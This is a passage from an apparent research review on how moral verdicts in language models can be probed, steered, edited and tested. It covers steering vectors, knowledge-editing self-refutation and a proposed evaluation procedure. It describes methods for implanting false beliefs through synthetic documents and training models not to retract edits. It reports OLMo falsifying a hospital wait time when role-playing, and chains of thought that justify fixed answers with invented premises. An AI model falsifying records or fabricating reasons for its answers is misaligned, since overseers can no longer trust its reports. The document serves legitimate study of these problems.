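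A direction can carry over even if the cutoff between categories does not. Suppose scenarios about care average 2 along the care direction and other scenarios average 0, so that 1 is a good cutoff. If Reddit posts about care average 5 and other posts average 3, the direction separates them just as well, but a cutoff of 1 would label nearly every post as care. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups of posts, which would not reveal a shift like this. The cutoff matters for edits because a verdict changes only when the model crosses from one answer to the other.

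A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose one activation is high when the model is about to answer "permissible", and another is high when the text mentions an injury. If every permissible act in the training set involves an injury and no other act does, a probe could predict the verdicts perfectly from the second activation alone. Changing that activation would change the probe's prediction but might not change the model's answer.

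The layer where probes work best also varies between models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used probes to predict which ethical frameworks a model would draw on at each step of its reasoning. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B but at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. In Qwen, steering strengthened the link between keeping to one framework and answering correctly, but in Llama it removed that link.

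### Parts that moral judgment shares with other judgments

To find out which parts a model actually uses, researchers have to change parts of it and see whether its answer changes. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words.

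Their test cases were pairs of short phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", followed by "is morally". The score for each phrase was the total probability of 14 approving next words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. To measure the effect of one head, they reran the mocking version with that head's output copied from the comforting run. If this raised the mocking score from −0.5 to −0.42, the head's effect would be 0.08. They repeated this for every head and divided each head's effect by the total for all heads to get its share.

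In each model, they picked ten heads that stood out on 73 moral pairs, then tested them on 227 new pairs. Of these, 80 were moral, and 107 involved other norms: prudence, etiquette, aesthetics, or the quality of evidence. In an etiquette pair, for example, a guest either greets or avoids the host of a party. The remaining 40 described better and worse things, such as harvests. Five people who didn't know the intended categories had rated how far the difference within each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

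The ten heads were chosen for their effect on moral verdicts, but they mattered at least as much for verdicts on manners or prudence. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 on average (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

Removing the heads gave similar results. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the better version disappeared, as a median over the 14 models. (The last three rows use a slightly different score, because the approving and disapproving words were less probable there.)

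| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is" | 18% | 21% |
| The phrase and "is" | 24% | 22% |
| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| The phrase and "is socially" | 37% | 35% |

On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The heads also responded to good and bad luck. Without the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the difference between winning and losing a raffle as they did for pairs about conduct.

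The evidence is weaker when models choose between options instead of producing a word like "good" or "wrong". When Liga and colleagues asked the models to pick option A or B, only about half the models were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. The tests also used short phrases without the usual chat format, so they don't show how a model reaches a considered verdict in conversation.

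The models represented morality as a separate category. When they were asked to complete "is a matter of", their most probable answer was the standard the human raters had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases. But removing the direction that carried this information lowered the preference on moral pairs by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. High probe accuracy also doesn't show that a head matters much to the answer. A linear probe identified the relevant standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time, but it did equally well with ten random heads, which matter much less.

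Some components that seemed moral responded to something else. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, and found that seemingly moral features mostly responded to the word "morally". These features were nearly as active for a phrase about a harvest when the prompt ended in "is morally". In four Llama models, removing selected neurons weakened moral judgments by 5% to 9% and had little effect on other judgments. But those neurons mattered about as much when the case was driving off with one's own seatbelt unfastened, which is a matter of prudence, as when it was leaving a child's unfastened. They seem to respond more to the kind of situation than to its moral character.

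Editing the shared heads would therefore be a poor way to correct one moral verdict, because it would affect judgments of manners and prudence about as much. Diffuse storage doesn't fit these results well either, since ten heads out of several hundred made a large difference. Models may instead represent the details of each act separately but evaluate many kinds of act with some of the same parts. ROME changes the details for one wording, which would explain why its edits carry over to too few cases.

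### How steering changes a verdict

In symbols, steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Researchers often scale v to length 1, so that α alone determines how far the activations move. If α is too small, nothing noticeable happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

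v is usually the difference between the averages for two sets of text, so it includes everything that differs between them. If the "permissible" examples are all about emergencies and the "wrong" examples are all about shopping, v will also include the difference between emergencies and shopping.

Liga and colleagues built a vector from the better and worse versions of the pairs about other norms, leaving out the moral pairs. Adding it also raised the scores of moral phrases in all 14 models. It raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40% to 240% of the original difference between them, so mocking the child scored as more acceptable too.

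A vector like this can seem to generalize well. In the invented example below, the model calls an act wrong when its score is below zero, and steering adds 1.5 to every score.

| Act | Score before | Score after | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the promise to the friend to help the stranger | −1.0 | 0.5 | Acceptable |
| Breaking the promise to the colleague to help someone hurt | −1.2 | 0.3 | Acceptable |
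| Breaking the promise to reach a sale | −3.0 | −1.5 | Wrong |
| Stealing a stranger's wallet | −5.0 | −3.5 | Wrong |
| Interrupting a speaker to correct a date | −0.5 | 1.0 | Acceptable |

The vector flips whichever verdicts were borderline before the edit, including one about interrupting people. The steered model therefore gives the wanted verdict on the friend and the colleague, and still condemns the sale and the theft. To detect the unintended flips, a tester needs unrelated cases that were also borderline, because extreme cases like theft will seem unaffected.

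Yu and colleagues also steered their models, using either the directions for individual foundations or combinations of related features from sparse autoencoders. They report that both methods predictably changed judgments related to each foundation. A vector for one foundation might affect a more suitable range of cases than one that makes everything more acceptable. But loyalty covers much more than promises, and the overlap that Reblitz-Richardson measured suggests that steering along one foundation would also affect the others somewhat.

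### Vectors for opposing frameworks

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tested whether steering can make a model reason by Kantian deontology rather than act utilitarianism, or the reverse. Xu and Sun recorded activations at layer 20 of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, once with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and once with an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a vector for that framework.

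Unlike the neutral instruction, the Kantian and utilitarian ones ask for an ethical framework and specify which one. Suppose an activation has two components, one for applying some framework and one for favoring duty over welfare. The neutral instruction gives (0, 0), the Kantian one (4, 1) and the utilitarian one (4, −1). Subtracting the neutral activation leaves the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), which point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88. They share the part (4, 0) and differ only in the second component, which has length 1 and makes up 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length.

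In the three models Xu and Sun studied, the average cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.85 to 0.90, and the part that separated them made up 5% to 8% of their squared length. The shared part closely matched the effect of telling the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one would not reveal this problem. If the Kantian vector raised the score for Kantian reasoning from 0.50 to 0.65, it would seem to work, and a random vector might have no such effect. But if the utilitarian vector raised the same score to 0.63, nearly all of the gain would have nothing to do with Kant. Xu and Sun's competing-target test therefore compares the two vectors directly:

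specificity for t = Y(t, v_t) − Y(t, v_c).

Here Y(t, v) is the score for reasoning by framework t when the model is steered with v, and v_c is the vector for the competing framework. In the example, the specificity is 0.02. Xu and Sun averaged the specificity over both frameworks and counted an effect as useful only if the average was at least 1/12 (0.083).

The vectors were built from 64 situations and tested on eight others. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each framework, judging whether the answer used the framework's standard, applied it to the case and used it to support the conclusion. Naming a framework without using it earned no credit. The controls included ten random vectors.

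| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction defining the framework | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Framework vectors, α = 3 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Framework vectors, natural strength | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural strength | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural strength | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

(Natural strength means that the vector moves the activations as far as the instruction does on average. The last row shows vectors for an optimistic or pessimistic tone, scored for tone instead of ethics.)

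At α = 3, every average was clearly below 0.083, and this was still true after Xu and Sun added 24 more situations. Between 5% and 31% of the paired answers were identical word for word, so the two vectors had the same effect in those cases, however the answers are scored. When asked about a teacher who suspects a student of cheating, OLMo gave almost the same answer with either vector as with none, recommending that the teacher follow school policy out of fairness and due process. With the Kantian instruction, it wrote about universal laws and treating the student as a means.

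The result at α = 3 is weak evidence that the vectors are interchangeable. That α was only a sixth to a half of the natural strength, and steering hardly changed the scores, so the two vectors were bound to look alike. The tests at natural and twice natural strength are more informative, but four of their six results were too uncertain to classify. Of the other two, one was clearly below 0.083 and one was above it. The one above was OLMo at twice natural strength, where both vectors reduced utilitarian reasoning, the Kantian one reduced it further, and the quality of the answers suffered. Still, all six results were far below the effect of an instruction, and the tone vectors show that the method can separate some concepts.

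One remedy is to subtract one framework's average from the other's, which leaves only the part that separates the frameworks. At natural strength, this difference vector had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction, no more than a random vector as long as the framework vectors. Random vectors had an effect because disturbing the activations lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. At four times the natural strength, the difference vector had 19% to 43% of the effect of an instruction, compared with at most 13% for random vectors of similar length.

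Another experiment helps explain why instructions work better. While the model read a neutral prompt, Xu and Sun replaced its activations at the last token, in every layer, with those from the prompt that named a framework. The next word matched what the instruction would have produced, but the answer as a whole showed almost none of the instruction's effect. When the instruction is actually in the prompt, the model can attend to it each time it generates a word. In-context edits have the same advantage over steering, which may help them affect reasons as well as verdicts.

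The scoring is a weak point. A second language model put the results in the same categories, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's (0.22 to 0.34). Xu and Sun scored the reasons in each answer, not the verdict, so the vectors could have changed some verdicts without changing the scores.

### A claim of precise control

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, claim much better control over the same two frameworks. They looked for branch points, layers where both frameworks rely on the same attention heads but on different units in the feed-forward module that follows. Their method has four steps:

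1. Train probes on ETHICS to find heads that predict the labels for both deontology and utilitarianism.
2. Find feed-forward units whose weights line up with the model's output weights for the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism".
3. To favor one framework, block the signal from the shared heads to the units found only for the other.
4. Run the model with each framework blocked in turn, and use the activations to extract a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d.

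They measured the outcome on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. After the words "From a", they compared the model's probabilities for the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". The table shows the utilitarian token's share of their combined probability after step 3.

| Model | No blocking | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
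| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six changes went in the intended direction, but blocking deontology made Vicuna less likely to name utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response.

For finer control, the user chooses a utilitarian share p, and the method computes how far to steer at every token. With a = d − u, the update in the published settings is

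h′ = h + ca, where c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − a·h) / (a·a).

This is the steering equation with c in place of a fixed α. Suppose p is 0.8, a·h is 0.5 and a·a is 2. Then ln(0.2/0.8) is −1.39, c is −0.94, and a·h′ is −1.39, as required. The formula sets the position of the activations along a, but whether the model then names utilitarianism 80% of the time has to be tested.

In LLaMA-2, the measured share after blocking missed the target by an average of 2.2 percentage points over 11 settings from 0% to 100%, compared with 15.1 for a prompt that stated the desired weights. Blocking's average error was 4.7 points in Vicuna, which needed an extra round of blocking, and 8.6 in Yi. But the prompt failed only at intermediate weights. When the prompt specified one framework alone, the share was within 0.1 points of 0% or 100% in both LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, closer than blocking came.

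The control is also less localized than the term "branch point" suggests. A layer qualifies if the units shared by the two sets, as a fraction of all units in either, fall below a threshold. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold at 1, so every layer qualified unless its two sets were identical. Units belonging to only one framework made up about 15% to 26% of a layer. Steering LLaMA-2 at its best single layer instead of at every branch point raised the average error from 2.2 to 10.3 points.

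### Why the two studies disagree

| | Xu and Sun | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1, OLMo-3, Qwen3.5 | LLaMA-2, Vicuna, Yi-1.5 |
| Source of the vectors | Instructions to apply a framework | Runs with one framework blocked |
| Where they steer | Mostly one layer | Every branch point |
| Strength | Fixed | Recomputed at every token |
| Main outcome | Reasons given in the whole answer | Which framework the model names |
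| Main comparisons | Competing vectors, random vectors, instructions | Instructions, other steering methods |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies measure. To raise the utilitarian share from 62% to 99%, steering only has to make "utilitarianism" about 60 times as probable relative to "deontology", and the reasons the model then gives might hardly change. Yuan and colleagues also select units by their link to the two words whose probabilities they later measure, so their method may partly act on the words themselves. Blocking the same number of random units, or units linked to unrelated words, would help to rule this out.

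People who read 100 answers from each model judged that the reasons matched the named framework in 81% of LLaMA-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. However, the readers saw the name first, and many reasons fit either framework. For example, "Lying would damage their friendship" could express a duty to a friend or a concern about consequences. A stricter test would remove the names and ask readers to score each answer for both frameworks.

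The methods also differ enough that both results could be right. Xu and Sun tried a direction that separates the frameworks, but they built it from instructions and did not reproduce the blocking or the changing strength. When Yuan and colleagues built directions from prompts that named the frameworks and steered at every branch point, LLaMA-2 still favored utilitarianism 50% of the time when the target was 0%. This fits Xu and Sun's finding that such prompts make poor steering vectors. Someone would need to run both methods on the same models, with the same scoring, to find out whether the results conflict.

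Neither study shows how changing the moral framework affects verdicts. A Kantian and a utilitarian would both tell the teacher not to falsify evidence, and both might let someone break a minor promise to help an injured stranger. Changing the framework could therefore leave the verdict on the promise unchanged while altering verdicts on many other cases.

To make an edit reach the right cases, it would be more useful to find out whether a model has separate directions for the weight of a promise and the urgency of an emergency. A researcher could build one vector from pairs of cases that differ only in how serious the promise is, and another from pairs that differ only in how badly someone needs help. The competing-target test would then use the lonely neighbor and the borrowed car. If promises count for less, the model should accept comforting the neighbor but not taking the car. If emergencies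 count for more, it should do the reverse. If it accepted both acts with each vector, the vectors would probably just be making it more permissive.

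## When an edited verdict contradicts the model's own reasoning

After an edit changes the verdict in the promise case to "permissible", the new verdict can conflict with at least four other things the model produces.

| The new verdict clashes with | Example | Is this a logical contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on an analogous case | The model still calls it wrong to break a promise to a colleague to help someone hurt | No, because a relevant difference could justify both verdicts |
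| A principle the model still states | "Breaking a promise without the other person's consent is always wrong" | Yes, if the friend has not consented; no, if the principle says only that promises usually bind |
| The chain of thought before the answer | The model reasons to "so breaking the promise would be wrong", then answers "permissible" | Yes, if the reasoning ends in the opposite verdict; no, if it only lists points against the act |
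| What the model does when it must act | As an agent, the model walks past the stranger to keep the appointment | No, because an action is not a statement |

A tester can check whether a relevant difference explains the first kind of clash by asking the model how the two cases differ. If it answers that the colleague's job depends on the meeting, but the description doesn't mention this, it probably invented the difference to fit its verdicts.

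A permissible act is optional, so the model's actions would clash with its verdict only if a stronger edit made it answer that stopping to help is required. A model that gave this answer and then walked on would resemble a person who acts against their better judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will.

CounterMoral and BehaviorBench, the two benchmarks of moral edits, score answers one at a time, so they can't reveal any of these conflicts. The closest measurements come from tests of edited facts.

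### How forced answers hide a conflict

Many editing studies never let the edited model write an answer of its own. They score forced answers, a procedure also known as teacher forcing. The scorer gives the model the question and checks whether the first token of the wanted answer is the most probable next token. It then adds that token to the text, whatever the model would have written, and checks the second token in the same way. If x is the question and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the wanted answer, the score is

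(number of positions i where yᵢ is the most probable token after x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / n.

This procedure skips a reasoning model's reasoning. The model might normally write 300 words about promises and injuries before answering, but the scorer puts the target answer directly after the question. The scorer also ignores anything after the answer's last token, so a model that would have written "Permissible. Wait, no, she gave her word" still gets the full score.

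*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with free writing in edited models that take images as well as text. The edits changed how pictures were identified. For example, one edit relabeled a picture of the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Forced answers scored close to 100%, but when the reasoning model Vision-R1 wrote freely, it identified the library correctly and rejected the edit.

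A free answer counted as a success only if it gave the new answer and its reasoning relied on the edited fact. For Vision-R1, this score was between 5.5 and 99 percentage points lower than the forced-answer score, depending on the editing method and whether the picture contradicted the edit. For LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the difference was always under 23 points.

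The 99-point difference is a poor measure of conflict because it comes from WISE, an editing method that left 68% of Vision-R1's outputs garbled or repetitive and none in the required format. In-context editing doesn't change the weights, so it gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows the success rate of in-context editing when the question came with a new photograph of the same subject.

| Model | Picture compatible with the edit | Picture contradicts the edit |
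|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' ability to reason against the edit. But Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in chain of thought, resisted the edits more than Vision-R1 did. A more capable model may be less likely to repeat a false statement, whether or not it writes out its reasoning first.

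It also seems reasonable for a model to rely on a photograph over a sentence that contradicts it. Moral cases are similar in one respect, because the description itself contains the reasons for the old verdict. For example, the phrase "breaking a promise to meet a friend" includes the main reason against the edited verdict, and the model processes that phrase every time it judges the case.

### Edited models that take back the new answer

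He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, also let models write freely and had another model judge the answers. They edited 100 facts, one at a time, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it answers. ROME succeeded on 36% of the exact questions, and AlphaEdit, a later method of the same kind, succeeded on 43%. The in-context method IKE succeeded on 94%.

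They report that the model's reasoning often brings back outdated knowledge, but in their published example the model rejected the edit without returning to the old answer. The edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is the son of Oedipus. The edited model wrote "Dagobert?", then "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I, who was a Frankish king like Dagobert. In another example, an edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model falsely claimed that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules and gave the correct answer, "Hercules".

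He and colleagues found these examples by reading individual answers and don't report how often they occur. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so some of the failures may be reasoning that was cut off.

An edited model could also reason badly because the edit damaged it, rather than because the new fact conflicts with what it knows. In a successor to that benchmark, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of such damage. Let s be the typical size of a layer's activations along some direction, and let c be the change that an edit makes along it. The relative change is

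R = |c| / s.

A change of 0.1 is small compared with the original signal if s is 10 (R = 0.01) but much larger than it if s is 0.001 (R = 100). In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Ren and colleagues list, s was at least four million times as large in the strongest direction as in the weakest. They don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so a large R there doesn't necessarily harm the model's reasoning.

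The 2025 results suggest that damage builds up over many edits. The reasoning model's average score on mathematics tests fell only slightly after ten ROME edits, from 53.5% to 50.7%, but it was zero after 100. So general damage probably explains few of the failures after a single edit.

In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the self-refutation rate, which is how often an edited model gives the new answer and then denies it. They asked two questions about each edit. The first was direct, and the second offered both the old and the new answer and told the model to describe the subject before choosing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the self-refutation rate on the direct question alone ranged from 4.1% to 29.3%, depending on the editing method. With both questions, it reached nearly 30% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA.

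To test whether faulty editing methods were the cause, Li and colleagues put the new fact at the start of unedited models' replies and let the models continue. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct retracted it 95.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that isolated facts inherently conflict with the rest of a model's knowledge, so better editing methods can help only a little.

But an unedited model that corrects a false statement is working as it should. The 95.6% figure seems more useful as an estimate of how often a model would refute itself if an edit changed only the opening words of its answer. On the same model, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had self-refutation rates of roughly 27% to 45%, so their edits evidently changed more than the opening words.

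When the prompt included a story that explained the new fact, the unedited Qwen model took back the forced statement much less often, only 6.6% of the time. For the Eiffel Tower, the story might be that engineers dismantled it and moved it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement.

Li and colleagues then trained models to answer without the story as they would have answered with it. Their method, CODE, has two stages:

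1. The unedited model, with the story in its prompt, writes several lines of reasoning. The method keeps the one that makes the new answer most probable, and LoRA trains the model to reproduce it without the story.
2. The trained model writes its own reasoning without the story. At each token, further training moves its probabilities toward those of the unedited model that can see the story.

This brought self-refutation down to between 4.4% and 11.9%. On one set of questions, training Qwen without the stories raised its rate from 5.8% to 54.4%. A low rate isn't always a good sign. With one incomplete version of CODE, Llama had a rate of 0.9% but got only 10.9% of the single-step factual questions right, so the model presumably had few new answers to contradict.

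For a moral edit, a stated reason would replace the story. The forced opening is easy to adapt. A tester could start the unedited model's reply with "Permissible" and count how often the model then calls the act wrong, which would show how strongly it favors the old verdict. Remarks such as "though some would disagree" should not count as retractions.

### How much reasoning changes unedited verdicts

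Reasoning can change a model's verdicts even when nobody has edited them, so if an edited verdict disappears when the model reasons, the edit may not be the cause. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning mode on and with it off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, giving a verdict and choosing one of six labels for its ethical framework. The table compares the majority answers.

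| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur infers that reasoning changes a model's rationale more often than its verdict. Some of that difference is probably noise, because framework labels vary more than verdicts even when the mode stays the same. When a model answered each of the 100 scenarios three times in the same mode, its verdicts disagreed on at most 7 scenarios and its labels on 4 to 22.

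In 21 scenarios, the models disagreed with one another when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur treats this result as tentative. Another reason for caution is that Madur picked these scenarios for their disagreement, so a second round of answers would tend to show more agreement even if reasoning had no effect. For the same reason, some of the 79 unanimous scenarios should show disagreement the second time, and four did.

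These figures give a rough baseline for edits. If reasoning overturned 30% of edited verdicts in a similar set of cases, its ordinary effect could explain only a small share of those reversals.

A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its choice. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. Other language models sorted over 600 answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. They placed 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for people. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

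Kasat and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons from Kohlberg's higher stages of moral development alongside choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. They call this moral decoupling and treat it as logical incoherence. That seems too strong, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and the same choice can rest on reasons from different stages. For example, someone might keep a promise to a friend because breaking it would upset the friend, or because a free society depends on trust.

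The uniform style of the answers matters more for editing, because a model that talks about dignity and universal principles whatever the dilemma will probably do so for an edited verdict too. If it defends breaking the promise in those terms, that is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed its principles.

### When a model acts against its own judgment

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models do what they judge to be right, using 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral rule brings some advantage. In one scenario, a hospital earns a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38, and the bonus would pay for three jobs, including that of Dana, who enters the data. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says whether she should enter 38 or 29. In a separate conversation, the model plays Dana and chooses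 which number to enter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter 38, but when playing Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

OLMo-3 took the option it had judged wrong in one of every five scenarios that passed a screen based on the model's own actions, and did so less often in matching versions without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its judgment, but Reblitz-Richardson detected no gap between judgment and action in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same Llama-3.1 base weights. How a model acts on an edited verdict may therefore depend on later training as well as on the edit, so a result for one assistant may not hold for another built on the same weights.

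The two conversations differed in point of view, but also in whether the model reasoned first. It reasoned before judging, but had to act by giving a single letter. This difference could explain part of the gap. In both models that showed the gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting brought choices closer to the model's judgment than an unrelated writing task of the same length did.

But this reasoning seemed to push the models toward whatever rule the scenario stated. In scenarios where following a written approval procedure would harm someone who was not present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 toward the procedure about as strongly as before. In Llama-3.1, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size.

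This suggests a risk for moral edits. Suppose an edited model answers that people are required to stop for the stranger, but its instructions as an agent say "Always keep appointments." Reasoning before it acts might make the model less likely to stop, because its context contains the written rule but not the edited verdict.

### Whether reasoning produces the verdict or justifies it

A model's chain of thought may produce its verdict, or may only justify a verdict that was already fixed. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the model's final answer in its activations before the reasoning began. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The moral questions came from Social Chemistry 101 and were about whether an everyday behavior is acceptable.

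They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:". Given one case that the model would go on to call acceptable and one that it would call unacceptable, the moral probes ranked the pair correctly at least 99.3% of the time. The probes for logic puzzles ranked pairs correctly 69% to 88% of the time. Reasoning improved accuracy on the logic puzzles in most models but hardly affected it on the moral questions.

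This fits the idea that moral reasoning comes after the verdict. But these questions are easy, so a model could settle on an answer at once and still reach it again by genuine reasoning. Cox and colleagues therefore also steered the models along the probe's direction while they reasoned. This often reversed the answer, and the written reasoning sometimes included a made-up premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, or a conclusion that didn't follow from its true premises. The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so some of its effect may have been direct rather than through the reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering rarely changed the answer.

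The two possibilities make different predictions for an edit that changes what the model would answer without reasoning.

| Test | If reasoning produces the verdict | If reasoning justifies the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without reasoning, then with it | "Permissible", then "wrong" | "Permissible" both times |
| Read the reasoning | It weighs the promise and the injury as it did before the edit | It contains new or invented points in favor of breaking the promise |
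| Insert the unedited model's reasoning before the answer | "Wrong" | "Permissible" |

An answer of "wrong" in the third test would show that reasoning can override the edited verdict, but not that reasoning normally produces the verdict. A model can form an answer before it reasons and still change it when the reasoning text contradicts it. In another of Cox and colleagues' tasks, models judged whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, and their answers were almost fully predictable before the reasoning. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a flawed version, every model changed more than half of its answers.

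The editing method should matter too. When a model reasons, it usually restates the case in its own words, and ROME's change is much weaker for reworded actions. A model that writes "she would be letting her friend down" may therefore start to reason from associations that the edit hardly changed. This effect might be small, because the original wording stays in the prompt and can still influence the reasoning. With an in-context edit, the new verdict also stays in the prompt, but the model's reasoning can explicitly contradict it.

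### Training on thousands of documents

An edit would be more likely to survive reasoning if the model had learned the new claim together with everything that supports it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with synthetic document fine-tuning. They start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then plans, writes and revises 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Finally, they use LoRA to train the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated answers.

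Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They compared training on documents with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. The prompts and the documents both led models to use the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but only the claims implanted with documents usually survived a challenge. The challenges included telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also report that the claims held up when a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, thought for longer.

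Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. If moral verdicts behave similarly, training on documents might firmly instill the promise verdict, which many people already accept, but not the approval of theft.

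Several of these tests could be applied to a moral claim, though none of them transfers perfectly.

| Test of a factual claim | Counterpart in the promise case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do a task that depends on the claim | Draft advice for someone who missed a meeting to help a stranger | Good advice depends on more than whether the act was permissible |
| Answer a question about its consequences | Does the friend have grounds to blame the person? | Few consequences follow from a verdict alone |
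| Estimate a quantity that depends on it | None | A verdict doesn't imply any numbers |
| Defend the claim in a debate | Another model argues for keeping the promise | A good argument ought to change the model's mind |
| Check with a probe whether the model represents it as true | Compare it with verdicts that the model holds firmly | People disagree about which moral statements are true |

The debate test needs the most adjustment for moral verdicts. Slocum and colleagues were testing implanted facts, so they could count any retreat from the implanted claim as a failure. Someone testing a moral verdict would need both good and bad arguments, and would want the model to be swayed only by the good ones.

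Advice columns and essays that approve of breaking the promise might teach a model only that many people approve. The model could then report this opinion accurately and still judge the act wrong. Even documents that state a principle can fail to change behavior. In the charter experiment, models still endorsed the charter while choosing the more profitable ship. So it would be important to ask for the model's own verdict as well as the common view, and to test how it acts.

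### A test for moral edits

The following procedure would measure all four conflicts using perhaps 100 cases. These should include some where the unedited model strongly favors one verdict and some where it only slightly favors one.

1. Ask the unedited model each question below several times, in a separate conversation each time.
2. Make the edit, and ask the same questions again.
3. Ask for the verdict without reasoning and then with it, and let the model finish its answer.
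4. Ask for verdicts on an analogous case and a contrast case, and ask what distinguishes each of them from the edited case.
5. Ask an open question about the principle, such as "When may someone break a promise?"
6. Put the model in the situation and have it choose an action. For this step, use edits that make an act required or wrong.

Asking each question in a separate conversation matters because a model that has just answered "permissible" may adjust the principle it states to fit that answer. Asking all the questions in one conversation would be a useful extra test of whether the model identifies a conflict and how it resolves it.

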